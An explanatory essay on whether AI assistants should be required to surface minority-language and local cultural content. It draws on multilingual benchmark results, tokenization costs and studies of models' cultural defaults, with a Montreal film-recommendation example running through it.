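# Should AI assistants be required to surface minority-language and local cultural content?

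## What the question asks and how an assistant chooses what to show

An AI assistant is a product such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini that answers in conversation, often after searching the web. People use assistants to look things up, follow the news and decide what to read or watch. Answers are usually a few paragraphs or a short list, rather than a search engine's pages of links, so they leave most things out. Several governments already make broadcasters carry a minimum of local or minority-language work, and some want comparable rules for streaming services. Whether assistants need such rules too depends on whether they steer users toward dominant languages and cultures and, if they do, whether the law should do anything about it. People tend to argue about both questions at once.

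The number of people who use chatbots for news is still modest. In Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), an international survey, 10% of respondents used a chatbot for news in a given week, up from 7% a year earlier. The share was 17% among 18- to 24-year-olds, and only 1% of all respondents named AI as their main news source. Using chatbots to look up information of any kind is more common, and probably growing fast. Schwartz (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* that OpenAI's Adam Fry put ChatGPT's search-like queries at about one-fifth of Google's volume, though OpenAI has not explained how it compared the two.

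### Where the Quebec films could drop out

Suppose a teenager in Montreal asks an assistant, in French, for five films to watch, and it replies in good French with five American titles. Nothing in the reply looks wrong, but Quebec has a film industry that works mostly in French. Nobody told the assistant to ignore Quebec's films, so they must have been dropped at one of three points between the request and the reply.

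The earliest is training. A language model learns to predict the next word from an enormous amount of text, mostly web pages, along with digitised books, press articles and encyclopaedias. *Generative AI* (2026), by the French telecommunications regulator Arcep, describes this process and names Common Crawl, which has archived monthly copies of the open web since 2008, as one of the main suppliers. The trained model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and its developer can have it always choose the most likely word or sometimes a less likely one. A request for good films is also a text to continue, so the titles that come up most readily are those that often appeared near talk of good films in the training text. That text leans heavily toward English and American subjects, as Obvia, a Quebec research network on the social effects of AI, stresses in *L'IA face à la diversité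 linguistique et culturelle* (2026). A model can therefore write fluent French while drawing its film suggestions mostly from English-language pages.

Models may also misread requests written in Quebec French. They process text in chunks called tokens, and Obvia explains that these often do not line up with the character sequences that carry meaning in Quebec French. Obvia's example comes from a simpler tool, an autocorrect that changed *tanné* (fed up) to *talentueux* (talented).

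The next step is retrieval, in which an assistant searches for documents and picks some to answer from. Not every request triggers a search, and a reply about films may well come straight from what the model learned. When a search happens, the assistant rewrites the request, sends it to a search engine or another service, and selects among the results. Each of these operations can exclude Quebec content. The rewritten query may be in English, or in French so general that the top results come from Paris. The search engine also applies its own ranking. According to Arcep, the criteria assistants then use to select and prioritise sources are largely opaque, so an outsider can see which pages an answer cites but not which ones the assistant passed over.

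The assistant makes its last selection when it writes the answer. A search may return a dozen pages, including a Quebec critic's list, and the assistant may use two. It can also use local material without telling the reader. Researchers at McGill University tested four assistants on 2,267 Canadian news stories, according to paNOW's *AI systems use Canadian journalism but seldom cite media sources* (2026). All four showed extensive knowledge of Canadian current events but rarely credited the newsrooms that had reported them.

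How much an omission at this last step matters depends on whether readers go on to the sources. In a Reuters Institute survey of 27 markets, 9% of respondents said they use chatbots for news, and 4% said they always or often click through from a chatbot to news sources, compared with 19% from a search engine. About half of the people who use chatbots for news therefore say they click through regularly, though these figures are self-reported. Readers have less reason to click through from a list of films than from news, since the titles are the answer.

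The right remedy depends on which step is at fault. More Quebec writing in the training data will not help if the search engine ranks Quebec pages twentieth, and a rule about search rankings will not affect a reply that the model wrote without searching.

Music offers a real case similar to the imagined one. Torregano (2026), in *What do AIs think about when we talk to them about music*, gave ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity a 150-item questionnaire. Their recommendations overwhelmingly favoured the rock canon (the Rolling Stones, Queen, Nirvana) over rap, classical music and contemporary French-speaking artists. A news site ran the survey with its own tool, so I would rely on it only for the direction of the tilt. We can't tell from the outputs alone whether the tilt comes from training or from search.

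The teenager may not have many Quebec titles in mind to ask for. *La souveraineté culturelle du Québec à l'ère de l'IA*, by a committee that advises Quebec's culture minister (Beaudoin, Duhaime and colleagues, 2026), reports that 12- to 17-year-olds there spend 0.3% of their streaming time on Quebec platforms. The figure classifies viewing by who owns the platform, so a Quebec film on Netflix counts as foreign, and real exposure to Quebec content must be somewhat higher. The problem is one of discoverability, which means how easily people come across content among everything else, especially when they are not looking for it. Quebec has now passed a law on discoverability, which aims, in the words of a cabinet memorandum (Gouvernement du Québec, 2025), for content to cross the path of those likely to enjoy it. A white paper on Quebec literature (Obvia, 2026) divides discoverability into availability,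 visibility, effective access and recommendation. A film can do well on the first three and still never be recommended when someone asks what to watch.

### Welsh, Hausa and Quebec French

Debates about "small" languages group together situations that call for different remedies. Welsh is a minority language, meaning that it has fewer speakers than the dominant language of the same state. Nearly all adult Welsh speakers also read English, so an assistant that answers them in English still gives them the information, but they lose a chance to use Welsh.

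Hausa has tens of millions of speakers in West Africa, but it is a low-resource language because comparatively little Hausa text is online. Models are trained on digital text, and Obvia notes that without a critical mass of it they handle nuance, local expressions, humour and sarcasm poorly. Someone who reads only Hausa may therefore get a poor answer, regardless of whose films it lists.

French is the majority language in Quebec but a minority language in Canada as a whole, so whether it counts as a minority language depends on which border one uses. Models have plenty of standard French to learn from, but Quebec's French-language work has a small presence on online platforms, where it competes with English-language work and work from France.

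Some languages fall into two categories. Icelandic is the main language of a country of about 400,000 people but has little text to train on, so the Icelandic government worked with OpenAI to improve GPT-4's Icelandic. The Indigenous languages of Quebec are both minority and low-resource, and Obvia points out that the province's new discoverability law leaves them out completely.

Language is also a poor stand-in for culture. An answer in fluent Hindi can rest wholly on English-language sources, and a list of five Hollywood films with French titles is still a list of Hollywood films. A work can also have local ties without being in the local language. Denis Villeneuve, who comes from Quebec, shot *Arrival* there, in English, for American producers, and it is not obvious whether a rule about local content should count it. Beaudoin and colleagues encounter this difficulty with the Quebec law,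 whose regulations must still define original French-language content. Works now circulate in several languages, many are international collaborations, and AI can dub a film and even supply the accent. They propose adding criteria such as the creators' origin, the place of production and the work's roots in francophone culture. That fits the purpose better than a language test, but it would lead to many more disputes about particular works.

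### When sameness is a fault

People who worry about this often speak of homogenization, a narrowing of the differences between outputs or between the people who use them. One form is sameness across answers. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for a metaphor about time, and their answers repeatedly used rivers. Each model repeated itself, and the models also resembled one another. The resemblance between models matters more to the teenager in Montreal, who gains little by switching assistants if they all give similar answers.

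Sameness across users means that many people get the same suggestions, or that their own work grows more alike. In *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, a review of research on variation in model outputs, Dhingra (2026) cites findings that people who brainstorm with models arrive at more similar ideas. Sameness across languages means that a question gets the same answer whether it is asked in French, Hindi or Welsh. This sameness is only partial, since Dhingra also cites studies in which models gave culturally different answers to the same question depending on the language.

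Variety and local content are separate properties, which is easy to forget when drafting a rule. An assistant could give every teenager in Montreal a different list of films, with only American films on every list. It could also give every teenager the same five Quebec films, which would be local but monotonous.

Some questions should get the same answer for every user in every language, such as the year of Quebec's first referendum on sovereignty, which was 1980. Jain and colleagues sort requests into eight kinds. They range from questions with a single right answer, such as which Spanish-speaking country is the largest, to requests for advice, such as a good Mother's Day gift. Variation is an error in answers to the first kind, while people expect different views when they ask for advice, including when they ask for five films to watch. The researchers tested the scheme by asking 22 people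 to judge pairs of answers, half of them using its definitions and half without. The two groups largely agreed on which answers differed in a way that mattered. The study was small, but it suggests that the scheme matches ordinary intuition.

A good recommendation fits the person, but Dhingra observes that personalisation tends to give users more of what they already like and that too much of it narrows their choices, so a recommender has to balance fit against novelty. A teenager who has spent a year asking about superhero films will get more of them from a well-personalised assistant, and may be happy with that. News falls between factual questions and recommendations. An election has one result, but an answer can rely on a Montreal newspaper's account of it or on an American one.

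### What "required to surface" could mean

An assistant surfaces an item when it shows, cites or recommends it in an answer, whether or not the user asked for it by name. A law requiring assistants to surface minority-language and local content could mean at least four things.

A requirement could oblige an assistant to understand a language and answer in it at some standard. *AI Is Rewriting the Internet. But in Whose Language?*, an internet industry association's opinion piece on CircleID, compares about 7,100 living languages with the 59 that ChatGPT officially supports. An official list is a rough measure, since a model may handle languages that its maker does not list. Such a duty would help a Hausa speaker a great deal but change nothing for a teenager in Montreal whose assistant already writes good French.

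A law could instead target retrieval by requiring assistants to include local sources or rank them higher. Prominence rules in television take this approach, requiring that certain channels have a visible place in the menu. A regulator could check compliance through the local citation share, the proportion of an assistant's citations that go to local or local-language sources. This measure would not cover replies written without a search, since they would have no citations.

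A quota would act on the finished answer by requiring, for example, that two of the five films come from Quebec. If it applied to every answer, the teenager would get Quebec films every time, even when asking for five Korean horror films. If it applied to the average over all answers, a provider could comply by giving Quebec films mainly to people who already ask for them.

The mildest version of the requirement would leave the five titles unchanged and make the provider either disclose how it picks sources or give users a setting. Arcep leans this way, calling for more transparent and traceable sources and for settings that let users choose their sources. A setting does little for a teenager who does not know what is missing. Disclosure could still give regulators figures that only providers now have, such as how often answers to people in Quebec draw on a Quebec site.

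## Tests of model ability across languages

All of these requirements assume that an assistant can read the language of the content it is meant to surface. A model that cannot understand a Hausa newspaper will not cite it sensibly, even if the law requires it to. On the tests that developers use most, the strongest models can now read many more languages than they could two years ago. But these tests measure less than they appear to, and they omit many of the languages that a law would probably protect.

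The standard test of a model's ability across languages is a translated exam. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a large set of English multiple-choice questions on school, university and professional subjects. Global-MMLU extends it to 42 languages, including French, Hindi and Yoruba. Because the questions are the same in each language, a model's lower score in Yoruba should reflect weaker ability in Yoruba rather than harder questions.

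### Scores in 2026

Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a page for software developers, lists how the company's current models do on Global-MMLU in 14 languages besides English. Each figure is a percentage of the same model's English score. These are five of the 14:

| Claude model | French | Hindi | Bengali | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 99.6% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 98.5% |
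| Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 99.2% | 98.6% | 98.3% | 96.3% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 98.7% | 98.5% | 97.2% | 96.9% | 93.6% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 97.7% | 96.6% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

All four models do worst in Yoruba, a West African language with tens of millions of speakers. Fable 5.2, the strongest, loses very little, while Haiku 5.5, the lightest, loses 13%. Many people use assistants on free plans or through apps built on cheaper models, so their experience may be closer to the Haiku row than the Fable row.

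Even the Haiku figures are a best case, because Anthropic ran every model at its highest reasoning setting, which few people would use to ask for a list of films. In the system card (the technical report released with a model) for Claude Sonnet 4.6, an earlier model, Anthropic reports that this setting raised the Global-MMLU score by about seven points compared with no reasoning.

The same system card has a fuller table by language and includes two competitors' models. The figures, from early 2026, are the percentages of questions that each model answered correctly:

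| Language | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 92.9% | 94.4% | 93.1% |
| Average of 15 high-resource languages | 91.0% | 92.9% | 91.5% |
| Nepali | 89.1% | 91.8% | 90.3% |
| Swahili | 87.0% | 90.6% | 88.7% |
| Amharic | 86.7% | 90.3% | 87.9% |
| Hausa | 84.1% | 88.8% | 86.7% |
| Yoruba | 80.3% | 86.2% | 82.4% |
| Chichewa | 78.8% | 88.0% | 85.5% |
| Igbo | 76.7% | 88.1% | 85.3% |

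Sonnet 4.6 got 23% of the Igbo questions wrong, more than three times its 7% error rate in English. Its eight lowest scores were all in African languages, while a middle group that includes Lithuanian, Telugu and Ukrainian averaged 90.2%, just below French and German.

The Igbo row also suggests that much of a model's performance depends on its developer. All three companies can collect the same public web pages, yet Sonnet 4.6 lost sixteen points in Igbo and Gemini 3 Pro lost only six. Google may have more Igbo text than Anthropic, but part of the difference probably comes from how much work each company put into the language, which a company can change.

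Models do better in South Asian languages. MILU is a benchmark of culturally grounded questions in ten Indian languages and English. Sonnet 4.6 scored 92.8% on it in Hindi, a point above its English score, and did worst in Malayalam, at 87.0%. Gemini 3 Pro reached 96.3% in Hindi and 91.3% in its two weakest languages, Malayalam and Punjabi. Progress at these high scores has since slowed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, reports a MILU average of 93.0%, against 92.9% for the previous model.

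Independent tests tend to find wider gaps, partly because they include more languages or weaker models. *Global PIQA* (2025) tests everyday common sense with questions written by more than 350 researchers from over 65 countries. One part uses the same culturally neutral questions in 131 language varieties, and accuracy on it differed by up to 68% between languages.

The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) covers seven tasks in 14 African languages, and every model in it did better in English than on average in the African languages. The gap varied by task. Gemini 2.0, now an old model, sorted texts by topic about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English, but translating into African languages was notably harder for the models. An assistant may be able to find and summarise a Zulu article well before it can write a good answer in Zulu, so a duty to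 include Zulu sources could be practical sooner than a duty to reply in Zulu.

### How far the gap has closed

Anthropic has reported Global-MMLU results for several generations of its Sonnet models, so their progress over roughly a year can be compared on one test. Sonnet 4.5, from autumn 2025, scored 79% as high in Yoruba as in English. Sonnet 4.6 reached 86% a few months later, and Sonnet 5.5 is now at 93.6%. Part of the gain from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 is due to test conditions, because Anthropic gave Sonnet 4.5 a much smaller reasoning allowance than its successors.

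Older figures come from a different translation of MMLU, so they are only roughly comparable with current ones. In the October 2025 version of Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, Claude Haiku 3.5 scored 46.1% of its English level in Yoruba and 64.7% in Swahili. Claude Opus 4, a larger and later model, reached 78.9% in Yoruba. Today's Haiku, the light model in the current range, scores higher than both.

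Earlier models did much worse in some languages than in English. On translated tests reported in OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from the first generation of ChatGPT, scored 80.3% in English, 62.1% in Swahili, 27.3% in Yoruba, 26.1% in Hausa and 6.1% in Amharic. GPT-4o mini already scored 58.5% in Hausa and 42.7% in Amharic. People still repeat findings from this period, but those findings no longer describe the best models.

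New models have not always improved on older ones across languages. According to *ChatGPT5 Multilingual Performance*, an article in the translation trade publication Slator, the standard version of GPT-5 did marginally worse than the older o3 in all 13 languages that OpenAI tested in 2025. The version that reasons before answering did slightly better than o3 in Swahili and Yoruba and slightly worse in French and German.

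### Why some languages lag

The most important cause is the amount of training text. Models learn little about words and place names that rarely appear in their training text, most of which is in English. According to the blog post *Checking in on multilingual large language models*, about 93% of the training text for GPT-3, the 2020 model that preceded ChatGPT, was in English. Developers now disclose less. Anthropic describes Fable 5.1's training data only as a proprietary mix of internet text, other datasets and text that other models generated.

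For many languages, the missing data often "simply doesn't exist" in digital form, says Surangika Ranathunga, a computer scientist from Sri Lanka, in Massey University's *AI speaks English*. Her team creates it by scanning printed books and mining web pages. The team has spent three years on a collection of just over 100,000 matched sentences in Sinhala, Tamil and English, one of the largest of its kind.

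The topics covered by a language's training data matter as well as the amount of data. *One Model, Many Personalities*, by the newsletter writer hilaryan, quotes Anthropic researchers who point to imbalances in the quantity and composition of training data across languages. If most of the digital text in a language were Bible translations and short encyclopaedia entries, a model could learn the grammar from them and still be unable to answer questions about pop music in that language.

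Tokenization is a second handicap, which affects cost more than knowledge. The tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, keeps common strings whole and splits rare ones into pieces, down to single bytes in scripts it barely covers. Its vocabulary comes from text mostly in English and other well-represented languages. Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, ran translations of the same sentences in 20 African languages through 11 tokenizers. With GPT-5's tokenizer, the median language needed 1.88 times as many tokens per word as English. Amharic, which has its own script, needed 7.4 times as many, and the N'Ko script, which some Bambara speakers use, needed 8.9 times as many.

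Suppose an answer takes 400 tokens in English, the provider charges $10 per million tokens, and the model produces 100 tokens a second. The English answer costs 0.4 cents and takes four seconds. At Somide's ratio, the same answer in Amharic takes 2,960 tokens, costs about three cents and takes half a minute. A model with a limit of 128,000 tokens per conversation can fit 320 such answers in English and 43 in Amharic. Someone with a flat subscription pays the same in either language, but a company in Addis Ababa that builds a health advice line on the model pays more for Amharic.

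The ratio probably overstates the bill for some languages. Somide compares tokens per word, so a language that fits the same sentence into fewer, longer words gets a high ratio even if its total token count rises less. If the Amharic text had three-quarters as many words as the English, the true multiple would be about 5.5. Somide acknowledges that word counts are unreliable for Amharic's script and for languages that build long words out of many parts. Tokenizers have also improved, with the average ratio falling from 3.31 for the one OpenAI used with GPT-4 to 2.38 for Google's Gemma 4, the best that Somide measured. Small European languages are affected too. In a study Somide cites, English took about 1.2 tokens per word, and Greek and Maltese took about 3.1.

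Models can answer accurately even in languages that cost more to process. GPT-5.2 Pro, a later model in the GPT-5 family, scored 87.9% in Amharic, higher than in Igbo and Yoruba, whose Latin script costs much less to process. The supply of training text and the developer's effort seem to explain accuracy better than the script does.

The last cause is training feedback. After a model has learned from text, people or other models compare its answers, and the developer adjusts it toward the preferred ones. If most of the comparisons are in English, the model receives many corrections for stiff or unhelpful English and few for stiff Hausa. It might then know the right answer in Hausa but phrase it like a literal translation. There is less evidence for this cause than for text and tokens because developers publish little about the languages of their feedback. Anthropic mentions hired workers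 who help choose between answers and test them, but doesn't break this down by language. A multiple-choice exam would also miss most of this problem, since the model only has to pick an option.

### Translated exams and local ones

A model can score nearly as well on a translated exam as on the original with limited knowledge of the language. If it has learned chemistry from English textbooks, it needs only enough Yoruba to understand the question. What it learned in English doesn't help with facts that people have mostly written about in Yoruba. *A New Framework to Help Every Language Thrive in AI*, from CODI, a coalition that promotes a multilingual internet, makes this point with the slogan "translation is not representation."

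Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) report in *Gold vs. Translation* that 27.8% of Global-MMLU questions depend on knowledge of a particular culture or region. That knowledge is often Western because Americans wrote the original exam in English. A Lithuanian version can therefore test how well a model knows the United States.

Benchmarks written locally try to avoid this. INCLUDE, for example, takes questions from regional school and professional exams in 44 languages. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 on both kinds of benchmark in June 2026, and it averaged 93.2% on Global-MMLU, 92.9% on MILU and 90.5% on INCLUDE. It scored slightly lower on the local exams, but the three tests cover different languages and use different questions, and either difference could explain a gap of two or three points. Anthropic reported only Global-MMLU and MILU results in its September system card.

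A model can have a good average score on local exams but know little about the place itself, because some of these exams test little local knowledge. Thellmann and colleagues asked native speakers to label 100 questions from local tests in each of five languages according to whether they required knowledge of a culture or region. The Danish questions came from citizenship and residence exams, and 97 required such knowledge. Only 22 of the Estonian questions did, because school subjects such as physics are much the same everywhere.

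Thellmann and colleagues gave 29 models a machine-translated MMLU and local tests in Estonian, Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Lithuanian to find out when a translated exam can stand in for a local one. A good substitute should rank the models in much the same order as the local test. On the local tests closest to a school curriculum, roughly 95 of every 100 pairs of models were in the same order as on the translated MMLU. On SwedishFacts, a set of questions about Swedish people and events, about 75 were, compared with 50 expected by chance.

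Strong models tend to do well on everything, so some agreement between translated and local scores is inevitable. The researchers therefore tested whether the translated score predicted the local one beyond what a model's size and its reading ability in the language already predicted. For Skolprov, which consists of Swedish university entrance and professional licensing exams, the translated score explained a further 12.8% of the variation between models. For SwedishFacts, the researchers could not distinguish its contribution from chance. SwedishFacts was also the only test in which models had to write an answer rather than choose one, and Thellmann and colleagues caution that this may account for part of the result. The 29 models were openly available and many were small, so the finding is more about what the tests measure than about how well ChatGPT or Claude knows Sweden.

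Other comparisons also suggest that translated tests miss something users notice. The *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (2025) cites research in which scores on local tests had a correlation of 0.68 with people's judgments of the models, compared with 0.47 to 0.49 for translated versions. It also cites a Korean comparison in which local tests had a smaller advantage, 0.94 against 0.86.

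The clearest failures on local knowledge come from Africa. *Afri-MCQA* (2026) covers the cultures of 12 countries in 15 languages, with 7,500 question-and-answer pairs written by native speakers and an English counterpart for each question. Open-weight models scored near zero on open-ended questions about images when the questions were asked in the local language or as speech. Control questions that tested only language also showed large gaps with English, so part of the failure came from not understanding the question rather than not knowing the culture. The strongest commercial models may do considerably better, but open-weight models are the ones that a local developer with little money can run.

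Ranathunga gives an example of such a gap. A model wrote an arithmetic problem for pupils in which someone travels from Britain to Sri Lanka with a gift of Ceylon tea, which comes from Sri Lanka. The sums in a problem like this can be right, and a maths benchmark would count it as a success.

### From knowing a language to offering its works

Most of these tests measure whether a model can recognise a correct answer, but an assistant has to write one. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) applies this criticism equally to local and translated exams, and describes measuring writing quality across languages as an open problem. It proposes having a model translate a text into another language and back to show what was lost. The method uses AI models as judges, and their own command of a small language may be doubtful.

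The choice of languages is a bigger limitation for the question of a legal requirement. Besides English, Global-MMLU covers 41 languages, most of them national languages with millions of speakers. It omits Welsh, Icelandic, Basque, Māori and every Indigenous language of the Americas. Developers' tables therefore don't show how well a model writes Welsh, although Welsh speakers are among the people most likely to ask for a law. *Global PIQA* covers 141 language varieties, including more of the smaller languages, but it tests common sense, not an assistant's ability to hold a conversation.

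A high score on these tests doesn't show that a model will surface local content. Fable 5.2's score in French is 99.6% of its score in English, so the teenager in Montreal will get fluent and mostly accurate replies. But the tests don't include requests for five films to watch, and a model could answer every factual question about Quebec cinema correctly without ever mentioning a Quebec film to someone who had not asked for one. The tests also measure what a model has learned, usually without a web search, whereas an assistant often searches first and can miss local pages at that step.

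Low scores are more useful to a legislator than high ones. If a model misreads one Igbo question in four, a rule that makes it cite more Igbo sources will also make it misreport more of them. Models have to improve in such a language before any duty to surface its content takes effect, or at least by the time it does.

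## Tests of what models offer when no culture is named

A request for a film, or for advice on how to greet a future mother-in-law, has different good answers in different places, unlike an exam question in Hausa or French. If the user doesn't mention a place, the model has to assume one, and the culture its answer reflects is its cultural default. To find this default, some researchers give models the questionnaires that social scientists use to compare countries, then compare the model's answers with those of people in each country. Others ask models for films or singers and count where these come from. Counting films is closer to what a law on local content would regulate, but most published work uses questionnaires.

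### Placing a model on a map of values

The best-known questionnaire is the World Values Survey, which has polled representative samples in more than 90 countries on religion, family, politics and trust since 1981. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used ten of its questions to make a map with two axes. One axis runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, such as tolerance of foreigners and concern for the environment. The other runs from traditional to secular values. A country's average answers determine its position on the map.

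In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2024), Tao, Viberg and colleagues put the ten questions to five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. They told the models to answer as an average human being, without naming a country, and for all but the oldest model they averaged the results over ten wordings of that instruction. They then placed each model on the map and measured its straight-line distance from each of 107 countries and territories.

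Suppose a model scores 3.4 on the self-expression axis and 0.5 on the secular axis, and a country scores 0.4 and −1.5. The gaps are 3.0 and 2.0, so the distance between the model and the country is √(3.0² + 2.0²), or about 3.6, which is a long way on this map.

GPT-4o was 0.20 from Finland but 4.10 from Jordan, with Libya and Ghana almost as far away. GPT-3.5 was closest to Sweden, and GPT-4 was closest to Australia. The researchers suggest that the English prompts, the English-heavy training text or the values of American developers could explain the pattern, and they worry that it may carry over into the emails people draft with these models.

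These models are now old, but the general direction has held up. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the exercise with 12 American, European, Chinese and Arabic-oriented models. Two refused too many questions to be placed on the map. Llama 3.1, for instance, refused questions about whether homosexuality or abortion is justifiable. The other ten all fell in the self-expression half, but not close together. GPT-4o scored 3.66 on that axis and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.28. Nine of the 12 were small models that people can run on their own computers, so the study covers few of the models behind popular assistants.

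Nguyen and Ahmad also found that a model's exact position is close to meaningless. Changing the tone of the instruction from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model, Mistral-7B, by 2.41 units, about GPT-4o's average distance from a country in the earlier study. For each model and question, they added the variation from rewording the prompt to the variation from repeating it, then divided the sum by the variation between models. When this ratio is above 1, answers to the question don't reliably distinguish that model from the others. For example, if rewording shifts an answer by 0.9 points, repeating the prompt shifts it by 0.3 and models differ by 1.0, the ratio is 1.2. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases.

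The order of the options matters too. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five leading models 180 opinion questions and changed only the format. The options ran either from "very important" down or from "not at all important" up, and the model replied either with a number or in words. On a scale from 0 to 1, people's answers in different countries had a standard deviation of 0.114, and the format changes often shifted the models' answers by more than that.

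Khan and colleagues also show that forcing a model to choose can affect the results. When they let GPT-4o answer "no preference" in comparisons of lives in different countries, it did so for every pair of countries. Other researchers had made it choose between two options and reported that it valued lives in some countries above lives in others.

Across many models and wordings, the default answers lean toward the self-expression values of rich Western countries. The maps don't support finer claims, such as that GPT-4o's values match Finland's or that one company's model is slightly more Western than another's.

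### How American is the default?

Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, used a different questionnaire, based on the work of the social psychologist Geert Hofstede. It scores a population on six dimensions, including acceptance of hierarchy, individualism and comfort with uncertainty. They asked each model the 24 questions 50 times, then measured its distance from a country by adding up the gaps between the two sets of scores on the six dimensions.

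The study compared eight models with six countries: China, France, India, Iran, Japan and the United States. Five models came out nearest to the United States, including GPT-5 at 87 points and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.1 at 52. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 came out nearest to Iran, which is hard to believe of either model and is a reason to doubt the instrument. Each dimension's formula includes a constant, which the researchers chose so that the midpoint would be 50. A different constant would move every model up or down the scale together and could change which country is nearest.

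Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) ran the most careful test of whether models default to American norms, in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*. They drew on a study in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated how acceptable 15 behaviours, such as flirting or reading a newspaper, are in ten situations. They asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to predict each society's average ratings, then to rate the same scenarios with no society named.

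For three of the four models, the ratings given with no society named were closest to that model's own predictions for the United States. For the fourth, the United States came second. But when the researchers compared these ratings with people's actual survey answers, the United States ranked anywhere from 4th to 24th of the 90 societies. The models' default ratings therefore match their predictions for Americans much better than they match Americans' actual answers.

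All of these studies treat a country's average as its culture, which Mwesigwa (2025) objects to in *Against 'softmaxing' culture*. The title refers to the softmax function, which models use to turn raw scores into probabilities, favoring what is common over what is rare. Mwesigwa argues that culture depends on situations and relationships, so pinning it down in a dataset risks stereotyping people, and that evaluators should begin by asking "when is culture?" instead of what it is. The paper does not offer a replacement measure, which a regulator would need.

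The objection is especially strong for minority languages. A model could match the Canadian average and still seem foreign to a teenager in Montreal. Welsh speakers are roughly one in a hundred people in the United Kingdom, so they barely affect the British average. Researchers can divide the data more finely. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) pairs countries with the language of the interview, including French in Canada, but it has only 13 such pairs and none for a language as small as Welsh.

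### Naming a country

If the default is wrong for a user, the easiest correction is cultural prompting, or telling the model which culture or country to answer for. An assistant could do this based on the user's location, without telling the user. Tao and colleagues tested cultural prompting by telling models that they were an average human being born and living in a given country. GPT-4o's average cultural distance from the real countries fell from 2.42 to 1.57, and its distance from Jordan from 4.10 to 0.36.

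For 29% of countries, however, telling GPT-4o to answer as someone from that country failed to help or made things worse. Its answers for Finland had been almost exactly right, but the instruction widened the gap from 0.20 to 2.43. For Switzerland, the gap grew from 0.45 to 2.48.

Luther and Brown found something similar with France. Cultural prompting brought seven of their eight models closer to the six countries overall, by 31% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 17% for GPT-5, while Llama 3.1 moved 27% further away. Yet every model told to answer for France ended up closer to the United States than to France. In that role, GPT-5 was 159 points from France and 75 from the United States.

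Models did worse in a study by Khan and colleagues, which compared models playing 15 nationalities with real answers from those countries. Even with an automatically optimised prompt, the models' answers were 1.94 times as far from the human ones as people in different countries were from each other. With an ordinary prompt, they were 6.14 times as far. Japanese people's answers would have been a better guide to what Nigerians think than those of a model playing a Nigerian. Models look better in the map studies partly because those studies reduce ten answers to two numbers, so a model that is too religious on one question and too secular on another can still land in the right place on the map.

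Newer models do better on broad values. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) compared answers from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash with World Values Survey results for 40 countries. It found that the models were accurate about countries' values but unreliable about how those values have changed.

Models do worse on everyday norms. In the study by Eriksson and colleagues, the societies in the models' predictions differed from each other by less than half as much as real societies do. The models were also poor at predicting which societies are stricter about a given behaviour, with average correlations between 0.23 and 0.33, where 1 would be a perfect match. They did well on kissing and flirting and badly on talking and reading a newspaper. The researchers think this may be because people write more explicitly about cultural differences over vulgar behaviour.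 The same reasoning could explain the better results on broad values, since social scientists have published a great deal about the World Values Survey and very little about norms for behaviour like reading a newspaper.

An assistant that adapts to a user's country will therefore often adapt to a faint and compressed version of it. An automatic setting would also need testing country by country, since *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the gains depend heavily on the prompt's wording.

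### Asking in the local language

Many users never state their country but do write in their own language. That is usually not enough for a model to reflect their culture. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, compared models' answers with opinion data in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese, and found that being skilled in a language does not make a model's answers reflect its speakers' values.

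When Eriksson and colleagues put their questions in the languages of the original survey, the models' answers varied more between societies, making up between 22% and 69% of the missing variation. The extra variation was more accurate in only two of the four models. People in Algeria and Saudi Arabia had answered the same Arabic questionnaire differently, but no model reproduced the difference, whether prompted in English or Arabic.

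*Jury Duty* (2026) asked models to rate images as viewers from a particular culture would. Most of the improvement in how well the ratings matched those of human viewers came from naming the culture, and switching the language of the prompt made little difference.

Answers to open questions seem to depend more on the language of the question. In *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate*, Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 questions about food, festivals, etiquette, habits and customs without specifying a culture, and asked them in English and Chinese. Between 38% and 48% of the ordinary answers in Chinese leaned East Asian, and 8% to 14% leaned Western.

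The researchers count both leanings as bias because their ideal is an answer that favours no culture, but a supporter of local-content rules would probably be pleased that a model suggests hotpot when asked about dinner in Chinese. The percentages are also uncertain, because AI models judged the answers. One judge model rated 99% of GPT-4o's English answers free of cultural bias, while another rated only 10% of the same answers that way.

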